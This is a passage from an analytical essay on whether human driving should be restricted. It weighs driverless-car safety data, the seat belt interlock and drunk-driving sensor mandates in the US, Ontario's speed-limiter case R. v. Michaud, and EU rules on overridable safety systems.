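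The biggest improvement was at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles instead of an expected 404. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which reviews earlier comparisons, notes that junctions also showed the largest reduction in a study of Waymo's first 56.7 million miles. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48%, and they now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Waymo did this analysis itself, although it publishes the data and its methods have passed peer review. In an independent study, IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had in the same places, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to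 the police.

The reduction in reportable crashes varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. By contrast, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two results cover different kinds of crash and different periods. Waymo also adjusts its comparison for the districts where its cars drive most, and dense districts tend to have more crashes.

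Another adjustment raises the human crash rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that US regulators estimate human drivers never report. Without it, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

A more serious difficulty is that the average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Sparrow and Howard point out that a small group of young or reckless drivers causes most road deaths, so a driverless car could be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers. A consequentialist, who judges a policy by its overall results, would introduce the car anyway. Someone who thinks it is wrong to trade one person's safety for another's might wait until the car was safer than most drivers, or even safer than the best driver. Sparrow and Howard expect engineers to close this gap quickly.

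Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo can't calculate their crash rate. But if they had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people driving the newest cars.

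The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so at that rate human drivers would have been involved in only three or four deaths over Waymo's total distance, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

The figures are also weak evidence about other places and companies. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, and none of the cities has much snow. Other companies don't publish how far their driverless cars travel, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the 50 reportable crashes it counted involving Cruise or the 10 involving Zoox. The premise that driverless vehicles are safer is therefore well supported only for one company's cars on city streets in mild climates, and a ban in rural Minnesota would need evidence from similar roads.

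### The extra risk of driving yourself

Suppose a safe driverless car is available and affordable, but someone prefers to drive. In Justia Verdict's *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?* (2016), the legal scholar Michael Dorf compares banning human-driven cars to requiring indicator lights. Few cars had them before the 1940s, and drivers could signal by hand, but nobody now thinks this entitles people to drive without them. As safety equipment improves, regulators raise the standard.

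One philosopher replies that we impose needless risks on others all the time. Someone who jogs on the pavement instead of using a treadmill might knock a pedestrian over, but this doesn't violate anybody's rights. He argues that we have a right only against *significant* needless risks, and that driving yourself doesn't impose one.

His main example is a drive around town for fun. The driver could have stayed at home and watched television, which would have endangered nobody, so the whole risk of the drive was needless. Yet hardly anyone thinks the driver wronged the neighbours. When someone drives to work instead of taking a driverless car, only the extra risk is needless, because the driverless car would have imposed some risk too. So if the drive for fun is permissible, driving to work must be as well.

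According to Waymo's figures, human drivers in its cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, and its own cars have about 0.7. By a rough calculation, the drive for fun adds 3.8 crashes per million miles because it replaces no other trip, while driving to work instead of taking a Waymo adds 3.1. The philosopher is right that the second number is smaller, but it isn't obviously trivial. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year in these cities instead of riding in a Waymo would be in one extra injury crash about every 32 years.

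He also thinks that drunk driving is different because it adds far more risk. American regulators estimate that a driver at the legal alcohol limit is about four times as likely to crash as a sober one. If the risk of sober driving is 1, driving at the limit adds about 3, while driving sober instead of using a driverless car adds about 0.8. This supports his distinction, but the risk added by driving yourself is still significant, at roughly a quarter of the risk added by driving at the limit.

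Müller and Gogoll use a thought experiment about hand grenades to argue that the risk of ordinary driving is not negligible, and that people don't accept such risks without getting something in return. Until now, people exposed to the risk of other people's driving could drive too. A passenger in a driverless car gets much less from this exchange, since human drivers endanger the passenger more than the passenger's car endangers them.

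The example of driving for fun also counts against the argument it was meant to support. People may tolerate these trips because they add little to a danger that everybody has to accept anyway. If nearly all other traffic were driverless, driving around town for fun might come to seem as inconsiderate as smoking in a restaurant.

A significant, avoidable risk does not automatically justify a ban on human driving. Sparrow and Howard concede that the law already allows much avoidable danger, for instance by not lowering speed limits. Whether a ban would be proportionate depends on what drivers would lose and whether a milder rule would prevent most of the harm.

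### What people would lose

Some drivers are already organising against a ban. The Human Driving Association, which had 10,000 members, wanted a right to drive written into the US constitution (UnHerd, 2019). Its manifesto put the slogan "From my cold, dead hands" beside a steering wheel. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a campaign group that supports such a right, reports that a Texas lawmaker proposed one for vehicles that use human decision-making.

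Udo di Fabio, a former German constitutional judge who chaired his country's ethics commission on automated driving, is also wary of compulsion. In an interview with Volkswagen, quoted in CleanTechnica's *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* (2020), he said people should be able to decide whether to give up the steering wheel.

Many people drive only to get somewhere and would lose little under a ban. Others value driving as an activity, and even Sparrow and Howard describe it as a way for people to exercise agency and express their personality. *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?* defends a right to drive but concludes that the harm to others justifies confining it to private roads. If the ban covered only public roads, enthusiasts could still use tracks, although a track is a poor substitute for a mountain road and not everyone lives near a track.

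An immediate ban would also make millions of cars almost worthless. People keep a car for about ten years, so Sparrow and Howard expect governments to begin by requiring new vehicles to drive themselves, with no manual option. Alternatively, the law could forbid manual driving on public roads in any car that can drive itself. Insurance might achieve much of the shift away from human driving without a ban, because driverless cars that crash less should cost less to insure. A gradual change would cost owners less, but it would prolong the period of mixed traffic, when human drivers might learn to cut in front of driverless cars, knowing that the cars will give way.

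The fourth premise is weakest where a ban would also make people dependent on a company. Sparrow and Howard predict that many people will stop owning cars and buy contracts for transport instead. Someone with an old car can evacuate during a flood warning, visit a district that a taxi company avoids, or travel without the company recording the trip, but a passenger can do these things only if the company allows it. A ban that let people own driverless cars and set their destinations privately would restrict them much less than one that left them with a choice between two taxi apps.

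### Keeping the wheel on stricter terms

Some ethicists favour a middle course, arguing that once a much safer alternative exists, people have a duty either to use it or to take extra precautions when they drive themselves. People could keep driving but would have to accept devices such as speed limiters, alcohol interlocks and collision warnings. This would also make mixed traffic safer, because human drivers would become more predictable to driverless cars.

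Ordinary driver assistance would not prevent as many injuries as driverless cars would. The insurance comparison implies that people driving the newest cars make only about 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, compared with 92% fewer for Waymo. Some of the 20% difference may come from who buys new cars.

Stricter devices could prevent more deaths. Carsten and Tate's model predicts that a speed limiter drivers cannot override would prevent 37% of fatal accidents. An alcohol sensor could stop drunk people from driving, and drivers over the alcohol limit are involved in about 30% of American road deaths. If both devices worked perfectly and speeding and drunk driving were unrelated, together they would prevent about 56% of deaths. The real figure would be lower, since drunk drivers often speed and no sensor is yet accurate enough to test every driver before every trip.

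Nobody has shown that driverless cars can prevent 80% or more of deaths, least of all on the country roads where many fatal crashes happen. If they can, the middle course would allow many deaths that a ban would prevent. But hard limits in towns are possible much sooner, work in cars people already want to buy, and let drivers keep most of what a ban would take away. For now, this makes the middle course easier to justify than a ban. The case for it would weaken if driverless cars proved as safe on all roads as they are in Phoenix and cost no more than ordinary ones.

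### Control without a driver

When nobody on board drives, the passenger, the software, the company's remote staff and the emergency services each have some of the driver's powers.

Passengers in a driverless taxi choose the destination and can usually change it during the trip. They can also call the company's support staff and open the door once the car has stopped. They can press a button to request a stop, but the software determines where it is safe to pull over. This takes a few seconds on a quiet street, but a passenger who feels ill or frightened on a bridge with no hard shoulder may have to wait.

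The fleet operator decides which streets the cars use, in what weather they run and which passengers it accepts. It can withdraw a car from service or suspend the whole fleet. Its remote staff also help the cars in unclear situations. At Waymo they mostly provide information the software requests, such as whether a lane is closed, and the software continues to drive.

This arrangement works badly if neither the software nor the staff recognise what is happening. In August 2023, shortly after California let two companies charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, a driverless car drove into a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. Project Syndicate's *Self-Driving Cars and AI Ethics* reports that the site had traffic cones and workers with flags. Almost any human driver would have understood the flags. The workers could see what was about to go wrong, but they had no way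 to give the car an order it would recognise. In the same month, a driverless taxi carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine that was responding to an emergency.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed a different weakness. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

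Sparrow and Howard had anticipated this problem. They doubted that remote operators could rescue cars, because each operator would be responsible for many cars and would know even less about the situation than a person on board. Human drivers also make mistakes at dark junctions, but they don't all depend on one support centre. A fleet that shares the same software and support centre needs enough staff for its worst day, and its cars need a way to clear a junction when no operator responds.

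Police officers and firefighters can tell the driver of an ordinary car to move, and if there is no driver, they can break a window and release the brake. With a driverless car, they may have to speak to the company's staff first. A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to keep a telephone line for the emergency services and to fit each car with a device that lets people at the scene talk to a remote operator. Officials can also order a fleet to avoid an area, such as the streets around a fire, and the company must pass on the instruction within two minutes.

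Two minutes is reasonable for keeping more cars away from a fire, but it is a long time for an ambulance stuck behind a car already there. Firefighters therefore also need a way to move a stationary car themselves, ideally one that works when the mobile network is down. It must be secure, because otherwise a thief or a violent former partner could use it too.

The power to stop a car remotely gives some power over the people inside it. A driver whom the police signal to stop can continue briefly to a well-lit place, but a passenger can't if an officer or company employee stops the car remotely. Emergency services have a strong claim to clear a road or keep cars out of danger, but a much weaker one to redirect an occupied car to a police station, or have the company keep its doors locked, without the legal grounds required for any other arrest.

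### A brake pedal for passengers

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish two kinds of human control. Direct control depends on a person's part in operating the machine, such as whether they can override its decision. Indirect control depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance, for example because engineers have tested it thoroughly. They report that by 2018 US transport policy had stopped assuming that a vehicle needs a human driver, while many states still wanted a person to keep control.

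American safety standards have long required a brake pedal. In June 2026, the US government proposed dropping this requirement for automated vehicles. That same year, Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat taxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals, came under investigation. The dispute is about whether someone on board must be able to apply the brakes. Removing the pedal need not make the brakes weaker, since regulators can still test how quickly a car stops.

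A passenger sometimes notices what the software has missed. Someone sitting in the car that drove into wet concrete might have seen the flags and braked in time. A brake pedal also works without a network connection, and having a pedal would make some people feel safer.

A brake pedal would seldom let passengers prevent a sudden collision, because most of them would be looking at a phone, talking or asleep. Even drivers of partly automated cars, who are supposed to be watching the road, often respond too slowly in an emergency. Some of the people whom driverless cars would help most, such as those who are blind, could not use a pedal for this purpose at all, and it would be no use in a car with nobody on board.

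The pedal would also cause needless stops. Waymo's cars have one injury crash in about 1.5 million miles. If a typical ride is five miles, that is one crash in 300,000 rides. If a frightened, drunk or playful passenger stamped on the brake for no good reason in only one ride in 10,000, there would be 30 needless stops for every injury crash. Nearly half of those crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and when the taxi is the car in front, harder braking makes them worse. In the earlier example of a car approaching a queue, up to 28 needless stops for each emergency were acceptable, but only because automatic braking was much more likely than the driver to prevent the harm. A passenger is usually less likely than a good driverless car to prevent it.

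These numbers depend on how safe the car is. If it crashed as often as a human driver, there would be only about five needless stops for each injury crash, and a pedal would be easier to justify. A regulator should therefore ask for strong evidence of safety before it allows a company to remove the controls. Waymo's record isn't strong evidence that the Cybercab is safe, because the Cybercab has different sensors and software.

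Müller and Gogoll leave open whether people in fully automated traffic should be able to take control in an emergency. An emergency stop button that lets the passenger start the stop and the software carry it out would keep most of the benefit of a brake pedal. The car would slow down at once but keep steering, check for traffic behind it and avoid stopping on a level crossing. The button would have to work without a connection to the company, and the doors would have to open by hand once the car stopped.

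## Law in the United States and Canada

From August 1973, the United States required nearly every new car to have a lockout that kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Congress banned the requirement fourteen months later. Since then, American lawmakers have found it much easier to restrict people who have already driven dangerously than to restrict all drivers.

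### The seat belt interlock

NHTSA originally wanted airbags, which protect people without any effort on their part. When it was clear that airbags would take longer, the regulator required the interlock as a stopgap. Albaum (2005), in *Safety Sells*, a history of airbag regulation by a former insurance executive, reports a congressman's statement that the idea came from the White House after President Nixon met Henry Ford in 1971.

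The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) explains how the seat belt interlock worked. The car started only if the driver was seated and the belt was either latched or pulled out more than four inches (10 cm). People had to sit down before they fastened the belt. Owners of earlier cars had silenced the warning buzzer by knotting the belt or leaving it buckled behind them, and the new design defeated both methods. If someone unfastened the belt during the trip, a warning sounded but the engine kept running.

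The interlock increased seat belt use. Observers in and around six cities found that 59% of drivers in 1974 models, which had the interlock, wore a belt, compared with 28% in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and a light. The share wearing both lap and shoulder belts rose from 7% to 48%.

The interlock was also very unpopular. By mid-October 1973, NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about it and estimated that over 98% were hostile. People called it inconvenient and an infringement of their rights, dealers blamed it for lost sales, and newspapers reported that some cars refused to start for belted drivers. Many owners disconnected it, often with a mechanic's help, and belt use fell back over time. *The New York Times* described the systems as "almost universally disliked", though in an insurers' survey at least 29% of drivers named the interlock among the features they liked least.

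NHTSA had funded only one study of the interlock beforehand, in rental cars. Drivers used their belts on 56% of trips with the interlock, about 50% with either of two kinds of reminder and 23% with neither device. The difference between the interlock and the reminders was not statistically significant, but that may not mean a warning would have been enough, because people rarely tamper with rental cars and an earlier study of privately owned cars had found no significant effect from the buzzer. A third of the drivers in the rental study said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

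In August 1974, the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to forbid the seat belt interlock requirement, after a debate in which members cited stranded motorists and appealed to individual freedom. The Senate backed a similar motion by 64 to 21. Ford (1974), in *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments*, urged Americans to wear seat belts but called the interlock "an unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual".

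U.S. Congress' *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974) ended the rule and barred any federal safety standard from requiring a belt interlock or accepting one as a way of complying. The same applied to any buzzer that could sound for more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key. Carmakers could still choose to fit either. NHTSA then required a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds. When researchers watched rental cars leaving Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with this reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder.

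Congress had therefore replaced a device that worked with one that did almost nothing. James Gregory, who ran NHTSA in 1974, believed that the interlock had saved lives. Congress's objection was still partly reasonable. The interlock was largely paternalistic, because it mainly protected the person it restricted, and it applied even to someone moving a car a few metres up a drive. From the mid-1980s, most states required drivers to wear belts or face a fine, and the Transportation Research Board credits these laws and their enforcement with large gains in belt use. Fines are less restrictive than a lockout and still increased belt use, but they came about a decade later.

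### What Section 24220 orders

In 2021, Congress ordered a far more ambitious lockout in Section 24220 of that year's infrastructure law. Burke, in *US House rejects effort to defund mandate on anti-drunken driving tech*, traces the provision to a 2019 wrong-way collision in Kentucky, in which a drunk driver killed the Abbas family from Michigan. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan congresswoman, then pushed for the provision.

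The section directs NHTSA to require new passenger vehicles to have technology that monitors the driver's performance for signs of possible impairment, measures whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, or does both. If the technology detects either condition, it must prevent or limit the vehicle's operation. It must also be passive, so the kind of breath tube fitted for convicted drivers would not qualify. The phrase "prevent or limit" leaves NHTSA a good deal of choice. It covers a car that won't start, and it might also cover one that can only move very slowly.

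Critics call this a kill switch, and some say the government would control it. Ron Paul Institute's *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile 'Kill Switch' Mandate* (2026) falsely claims that the law lets the government disable vehicles remotely. Section 24220 requires a system in the car that detects impairment and responds to it, but does not require any means for police or officials to stop the car from outside. Hughes's *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (2026) and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* both reject the kill switch story, which spread widely on social media.

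A better objection is that the car would disable itself, and might do so when the driver was sober. *Hageman Fights Law That Mandates Government-Controlled 'Kill Switch' In All Cars*, from Harriet Hageman's office, records critics asking in 2023 what would happen if the technology malfunctioned or stranded people somewhere dangerous. NHTSA takes the risk of malfunction seriously, since even 99.9% accuracy would leave a very large number of errors. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) answers that nobody has a right to drive drunk and that the law affects only people who do. The first point is true, but the second is true only if the sensor never mistakes a sober driver for a drunk one.

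A camera that checks a driver's eyes for signs of drinking also raises privacy concerns, because it could record who was in the car and when. Section 24220 does not require carmakers to send this data to anyone, but a driver who distrusts the system would want a law that forbids them from doing so. NHTSA lists privacy and cybersecurity among the problems it must solve before it can propose a rule.

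### The missed deadline

Congress gave NHTSA until 15 November 2024 to issue the rule, with a possible extension of up to three years. In January 2024, NHTSA published an early request for information, which drew more than 3,000 separate comments. It then missed the deadline, and its February 2026 report gives no date for a rule.

Part of the delay comes from the ordinary law on vehicle standards, which requires an objective test. A carmaker has to know with certainty, before it sells a car, whether the car would pass. Such a test is fairly simple for brakes, but alcohol sensors are harder to test consistently because volunteers can't all be made equally drunk. NHTSA has built a prototype that imitates a drunk person's breath and is exploring a similar device for touch sensors. Cameras that infer impairment from the driver's face and behaviour would need different tests. The regulator also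 can't study how a passive alcohol sensor performs inside a vehicle, because no production car has one.

Supporters of mandatory driver impairment sensors have little patience left. The Associated Press article *Mandatory driver impairment sensors clear a funding hurdle, but are they ready?* quotes Rana Abbas Taylor, who lost relatives in the Kentucky crash, on what she hears when manufacturers ask for more time: "More people need to die before we're willing to fix this."

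Safety awards and consumer information may put impairment technology in cars sooner than a mandate would. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) plans to make features that address impaired driving and other risky behaviour part of the criteria for its top safety award by 2030, and NHTSA is considering telling car buyers which models have impairment technology. Buyers would then decide for themselves whether to accept the restriction. Many heavy drinkers presumably would not, although in Taiwan riskier drinkers were more in favour of mandatory interlocks.

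### Attempts to defund or repeal it

Opponents in Congress have mostly tried to stop NHTSA from spending money on the rule. In November 2023, Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, proposed an amendment to do this, and the House rejected it by 229 votes to 201. The Federalist's *House Republicans Help Dems Preserve 'Kill Switch' Mandate* (2023) counts 210 Democrats among the 229, so Republican votes must have decided the result. Massie tried again in January 2026 and lost by more, 164 to 268, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026).

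The opponents did better in committee. In June 2026, the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 for an amendment to block the funds, which had a Democratic co-sponsor. Breitbart News' *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision* quotes Andy Harris, who chairs the caucus of conservative Republicans, on "Big Brother riding shotgun". According to MADD (2026), the amendment means the transport secretary "may study" the technology instead of having to require it. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'* (2026) reports that the committee then approved the whole spending bill by 34 to 27. Changing the law would still require approval from both chambers and the president.

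Others want to repeal the section altogether. Roy (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, proposed doing this through a one-sentence addition to a surveillance bill. Scott Perry of Pennsylvania is sponsoring the No Kill Switches in Cars Act for reasons of privacy and cost, according to McGreevy (2026) in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch'*. MADD (2026), in *End Drunk Driving by Opposing H.R. 1137*, asks members of Congress to vote against Perry's bill.

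In *Kill-Switch Update*, a column hostile to Congress's mandate, Fix (2026) noted that NHTSA had neither issued nor formally proposed a rule as of late October 2026. The mandate is still law, but without a rule, carmakers do not yet have to act on it.

The 1974 debate over the belt interlock and the current one over Section 24220 both feature stranded motorists and personal freedom. But the interlock was already in people's cars when Congress turned against it, whereas nobody has yet driven a car that meets Section 24220. The justifications also differ. A drunk driver endangers everyone else on the road, which may be why the full House has twice declined to block the mandate after voting heavily against the interlock. Support for the mandate will face its hardest test if the technology arrives and starts to stop sober people. In 1974, Congress turned against the interlock over stories of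 that kind, despite its effect on belt use.

### Delays to emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has caused much less outcry, perhaps because it brakes when an inattentive driver would have wanted to. Even so, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, an announcement of 24 November 2026, proposes moving the federal AEB deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032.

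Almost all new light vehicles in the United States already have automatic emergency braking (AEB), so the delay mainly concerns how well it must work. In NHTSA's preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in poor light. The agency is also asking for evidence on needless braking and its risks, which carmakers had raised as an objection. The proposal would give manufacturers two more years in which they could let drivers switch the system off.

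Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group that calls the delay unnecessary. The group finds it odd that the same department is hurrying to allow driverless vehicles, which depend on automatic braking. The department has also proposed allowing automated vehicles without a brake pedal. One reply is that a driverless taxi carries far more expensive sensors than a family car. But the taxis show that achieving the braking NHTSA wants is a matter of cost as much as of technical possibility.

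### Speed limiters for lorries and for new cars

In 2016, two US federal agencies proposed requiring fixed speed limiters on new heavy lorries and buses, and asked for comments on a maximum of 60, 65 or 68 mph (97, 105 or 109 km/h). Many drivers who own their lorries objected that cars would bunch up behind them or run into them. The proposal stalled until the lorry regulator revived it in 2022. The government withdrew it in July 2025, citing gaps in the data and safety concerns.

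As first drafted in January 2024, a California bill would have required all new cars to have a limiter that kept drivers from going more than 10 mph (16 km/h) over the speed limit. Legislators later replaced the limiter with a brief warning at the same speed, starting with 2030 models. This was milder than the intelligent speed assistance (ISA) already required in Europe, which warns drivers as soon as they exceed the limit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that vehicle standards are a federal matter and that a separate state rule could interfere with NHTSA's work.

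In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. A state that wants to slow people down can therefore more easily require a speed-limiting device as a condition of a driver's licence or sentence than require one in every car on sale. This reason for targeting individual drivers is unrelated to autonomy.

### Devices for convicted drivers

States have used alcohol interlocks for decades. NHTSA describes them as proven to prevent drink-driving among people with a previous conviction. A 2011 review of 15 studies by Randy Elder and colleagues found that drivers with an interlock had about two-thirds fewer new arrests for drink-driving than comparable offenders without one. The difference disappeared once the device was removed. British drivers likewise went back to speeding when researchers turned off their speed limiters.

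The two-thirds figure may slightly overstate the device's effect, because offenders who agree to an interlock may be more determined to stay sober than those who refuse. Comparing whole states avoids this problem, though states differ in other ways. Elinore Kaufman and Douglas Wiebe found in 2016 that states requiring interlocks for all convicted drink-drivers had about 15% fewer deaths in alcohol-related crashes than states that did not.

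Speed limiters for offenders are newer. In Virginia, a law that took effect in July 2026 lets courts order one for people convicted of driving at more than 100 mph (161 km/h). Washington State will require them from 2029 for certain drivers who want to drive again after losing their licence for dangerous speeding. Its law allows a small number of overrides each month, much like the rationed override that Carsten and Tate described. Illinois has also adopted a law for offenders. All three states use hard or nearly hard limits, which no American legislature has imposed on drivers in general.

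Laws that require speed limiters for convicted drivers meet less resistance for several reasons. Most voters don't expect to be convicted of driving at 100 mph, so they don't expect to have the device fitted. A court has also established what the driver did and given them a chance to dispute it, whereas someone stopped by a faulty sensor has nobody to argue with at the time. And because the usual alternative is a suspended licence, a limiter gives offenders more freedom by letting them drive to work.

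Interlock requirements still meet resistance. In August 2026, a California Senate committee removed one for first-time offenders from a drink-driving bill (KFI AM 640, *Lawmakers Gut Major DUI Reform Bill*, 2026). Support for the bill had been widespread in the state capital, according to Hepler and Lewis (*Lawmakers gut major DUI reform through 'hostile amendments'*, 2026).

### Is it fair to restrict only offenders?

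People who drive dangerously give others a reason to distrust them, and have little reason to complain if they lose a freedom they have misused. Drunk driving is also less common among drivers in general than among convicted drivers, so a sensor accurate enough for convicted drivers may still stop too many sober people if every car has one.

But drivers are convicted only after they have done something dangerous and the police have caught them. According to federal crash records, fewer than one in ten of the drunk drivers in fatal crashes has a recent conviction for drink-driving. Even if every convicted driver used an interlock and none could evade it, the great majority of the drunk drivers in these crashes would be unaffected.

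The distinction also treats every restriction as a kind of punishment, which innocent people naturally resent. A general safety standard applies to everyone, so it does not imply that anyone has done wrong. Every car must have working brakes, even if its driver has never needed to stop suddenly. Fitting a speed limiter to every car would not imply that the owners are criminals, just as fitting a speed governor to a lorry does not imply that its driver is one.

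A driver's past conduct seems to me a good reason to require a harsher or more inconvenient device, but a poor reason to exempt everyone else. A breath test before every trip is a burden for someone who never drinks, so it makes sense to reserve it for people who have driven drunk. A speed limiter set a little above the local limit barely restricts a careful driver's lawful driving. If its data are accurate and it allows for emergencies, the lack of a conviction is a weak reason not to require it.

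### R. v. Michaud

Ontario law required most heavy lorries to have a working speed limiter set to no more than 105 km/h, even if their drivers had done nothing wrong. Gene Michaud, a commercial driver whose limiter worked but was set to 109.4 km/h, received a ticket and challenged the law itself. The Ontario Court of Appeal decided his case in *R. v. Michaud* (2015).

Michaud relied on section 7 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects "life, liberty and security of the person". The state may take these away only in accordance with the principles of fundamental justice. He argued that the speed limiter put him in physical danger because it held him below the speed of surrounding traffic in many places and kept him from accelerating to avoid hazards.

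The first court agreed. According to *Judge*, a report in the trucking magazine Overdrive, the justice of the peace thought the law created more danger than it prevented. An American association of owner-drivers, which also opposed limiters in the United States, had helped to pay for the case. The prosecution appealed, and a second judge upheld the law. According to York University's *A Reluctant Justification* (2015), this judge reasoned that the 105 km/h limit was Ontario's highest legal speed plus a five per cent margin, and that it was directly connected to the law's aims of safer roads and lower emissions. Michaud died before the case was over, and his wife continued it.

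In August 2015, the Court of Appeal accepted his main argument but still ruled against him. *Safety Regulations and the Charter* (2015), a post on the Canadian law blog Double Aspect, recounts the court's finding that the limiter could endanger some drivers by leaving them unable to accelerate away from a hazard. This danger infringed their security of the person. *Safety, First* (2015), on the same blog, adds that the law was overbroad, which in Canadian law means that it reaches some situations where it does not serve its purpose. A rule meant to prevent collisions does not serve that purpose when it stops a driver from avoiding one. Under a 2013 Supreme Court decision, the effect on even one person can be enough for an infringement.

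Even if a law infringes a Charter right, section 1 allows it if the government can show that the limit is reasonable and justified in a free and democratic society. The government must have an important aim, and the law must advance that aim, restrict the right as little as reasonably possible, and do more good than harm. The court held that the limiter law met this test. Overdrive's *Societal benefits of speed limiters outweigh trucker safety, Canadian court rules* quotes Justice Lauwers, who called the law's purposes "pressing and substantial" and found that it "minimally impairs" the drivers' right. In his view, the public benefits of safer highways outweighed the harm. The Supreme Court of Canada (2016) declined to hear a further appeal, which left the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

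The court accepted that a limiter could endanger even a careful driver, but upheld the law because it expected other people to gain more. This was unusually frank, since defenders of limiters often say that the danger is imaginary or that only reckless drivers would face it. If the court's reasoning is right, many safety rules infringe section 7, since a seat belt can also trap someone in a burning car. Governments would then have to defend such rules with evidence of their benefits, which is demanding but not unreasonable.

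Two parts of the case are less convincing, one of which is minimal impairment. A button that suspended the limiter for a few seconds, like the one New York City later fitted to its own vehicles, would let a driver escape a hazard while keeping most of the benefit. It would also address Michaud's complaint better than his own setting of 109.4 km/h did. At that speed, a lorry gains only about 12 metres in ten seconds on one travelling at 105 km/h, less than the length of a typical articulated lorry.

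The other is geography. A limiter set to 105 km/h blocked no lawful speed in Ontario, where the legal maximum was 100. But Canadian lorries also drive in the United States, where many motorways allow 70 mph (113 km/h) or more. There, a fixed limiter blocks a legal speed and makes the lorry slower than the traffic around it. A limiter that followed the local limit would have avoided this.

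## Law in Europe

The limiter on Gene Michaud's lorry ignored local speed limits, and he could not override it. The European Union requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which does follow the local limit, but drivers can override it or switch it off. European law lets drivers overrule most of the safety equipment that it requires manufacturers to fit.

### Compulsory devices that drivers can override

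Regulation 2019/2144, usually known as the General Safety Regulation, sets the rules for new vehicles. ISA became compulsory for new types of vehicle on 6 July 2022 and for all new vehicles on 7 July 2024 (Council of the European Union, 2021).

The text that the European Parliament and Council adopted protects the driver's freedom. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) "shall not affect the possibility, for the drivers, of exceeding" the speed it prompts. Drivers must also be able to switch it off until the car is next started, although the car may go on displaying the speed limit. The system may use signals from roadside equipment as well as signs and maps, and manufacturers must keep errors to a minimum in real driving.

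Briefly overriding ISA works for a single occasion, such as overtaking. A driver who never wants ISA has to switch it off on every trip, and many presumably won't bother.

The recital that explains the switch, reproduced in the legal database Lexaris, gives the examples of false warnings, bad weather and conflicting road markings. All of these concern faults in the equipment, but the binding text lets drivers use the switch for any reason, so they would keep it even if the equipment improved. The text separately protects their ability to exceed the limit.

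According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the kinds of feedback manufacturers may choose from should be "comparably safe and effective". It is doubtful that they are, since the British estimates were that a soft limit would prevent more crashes than warnings would on every kind of road.

The approval test is also lenient, because it measures the share of the distance over which a car shows the correct limit. *Could satellite speed control become EU's next road-safety battle?* (newmobility.news, 2026) reports that the worst car Thatcham Research tested showed the correct limit for 91.3% of the distance, just above the EU's threshold, but at only 74.3% of the places where the limit changed. Limits often change at the edge of a village or the end of a motorway, where a wrong reading does the most harm.

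Drivers must also be able to override emergency braking, but it is harder to switch off. Doing so takes a sequence of actions, and drivers have to turn off lane-keeping separately. Both systems come back on the next time the vehicle starts. Drivers can easily silence the warning sounds, but doing so must leave the braking active. The same rules apply to emergency braking in lorries and buses. Since 7 July 2026, the braking system in every new car and van has also had to detect pedestrians and cyclists, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026).

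A drowsiness warning does not control the car, so the driver has nothing to override. Under the Commission's technical rules, the system starts working above 70 km/h and must warn drivers who reach the second-highest point on a nine-point scale of sleepiness, where staying awake takes some effort. For these systems, the regulation itself deals mainly with privacy. They may not keep data longer than they need to or pass any to third parties. According to the European Parliament, they also may not use biometric information such as facial recognition. American law sets no such conditions on the impairment sensors that Congress ordered in 2021.

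The EU requires new cars to have a standard interface that makes it easy to fit an alcohol interlock later, but not the interlock itself. National law determines who must fit one. This suits countries that order interlocks for convicted drivers, and it places almost no burden on everyone else.

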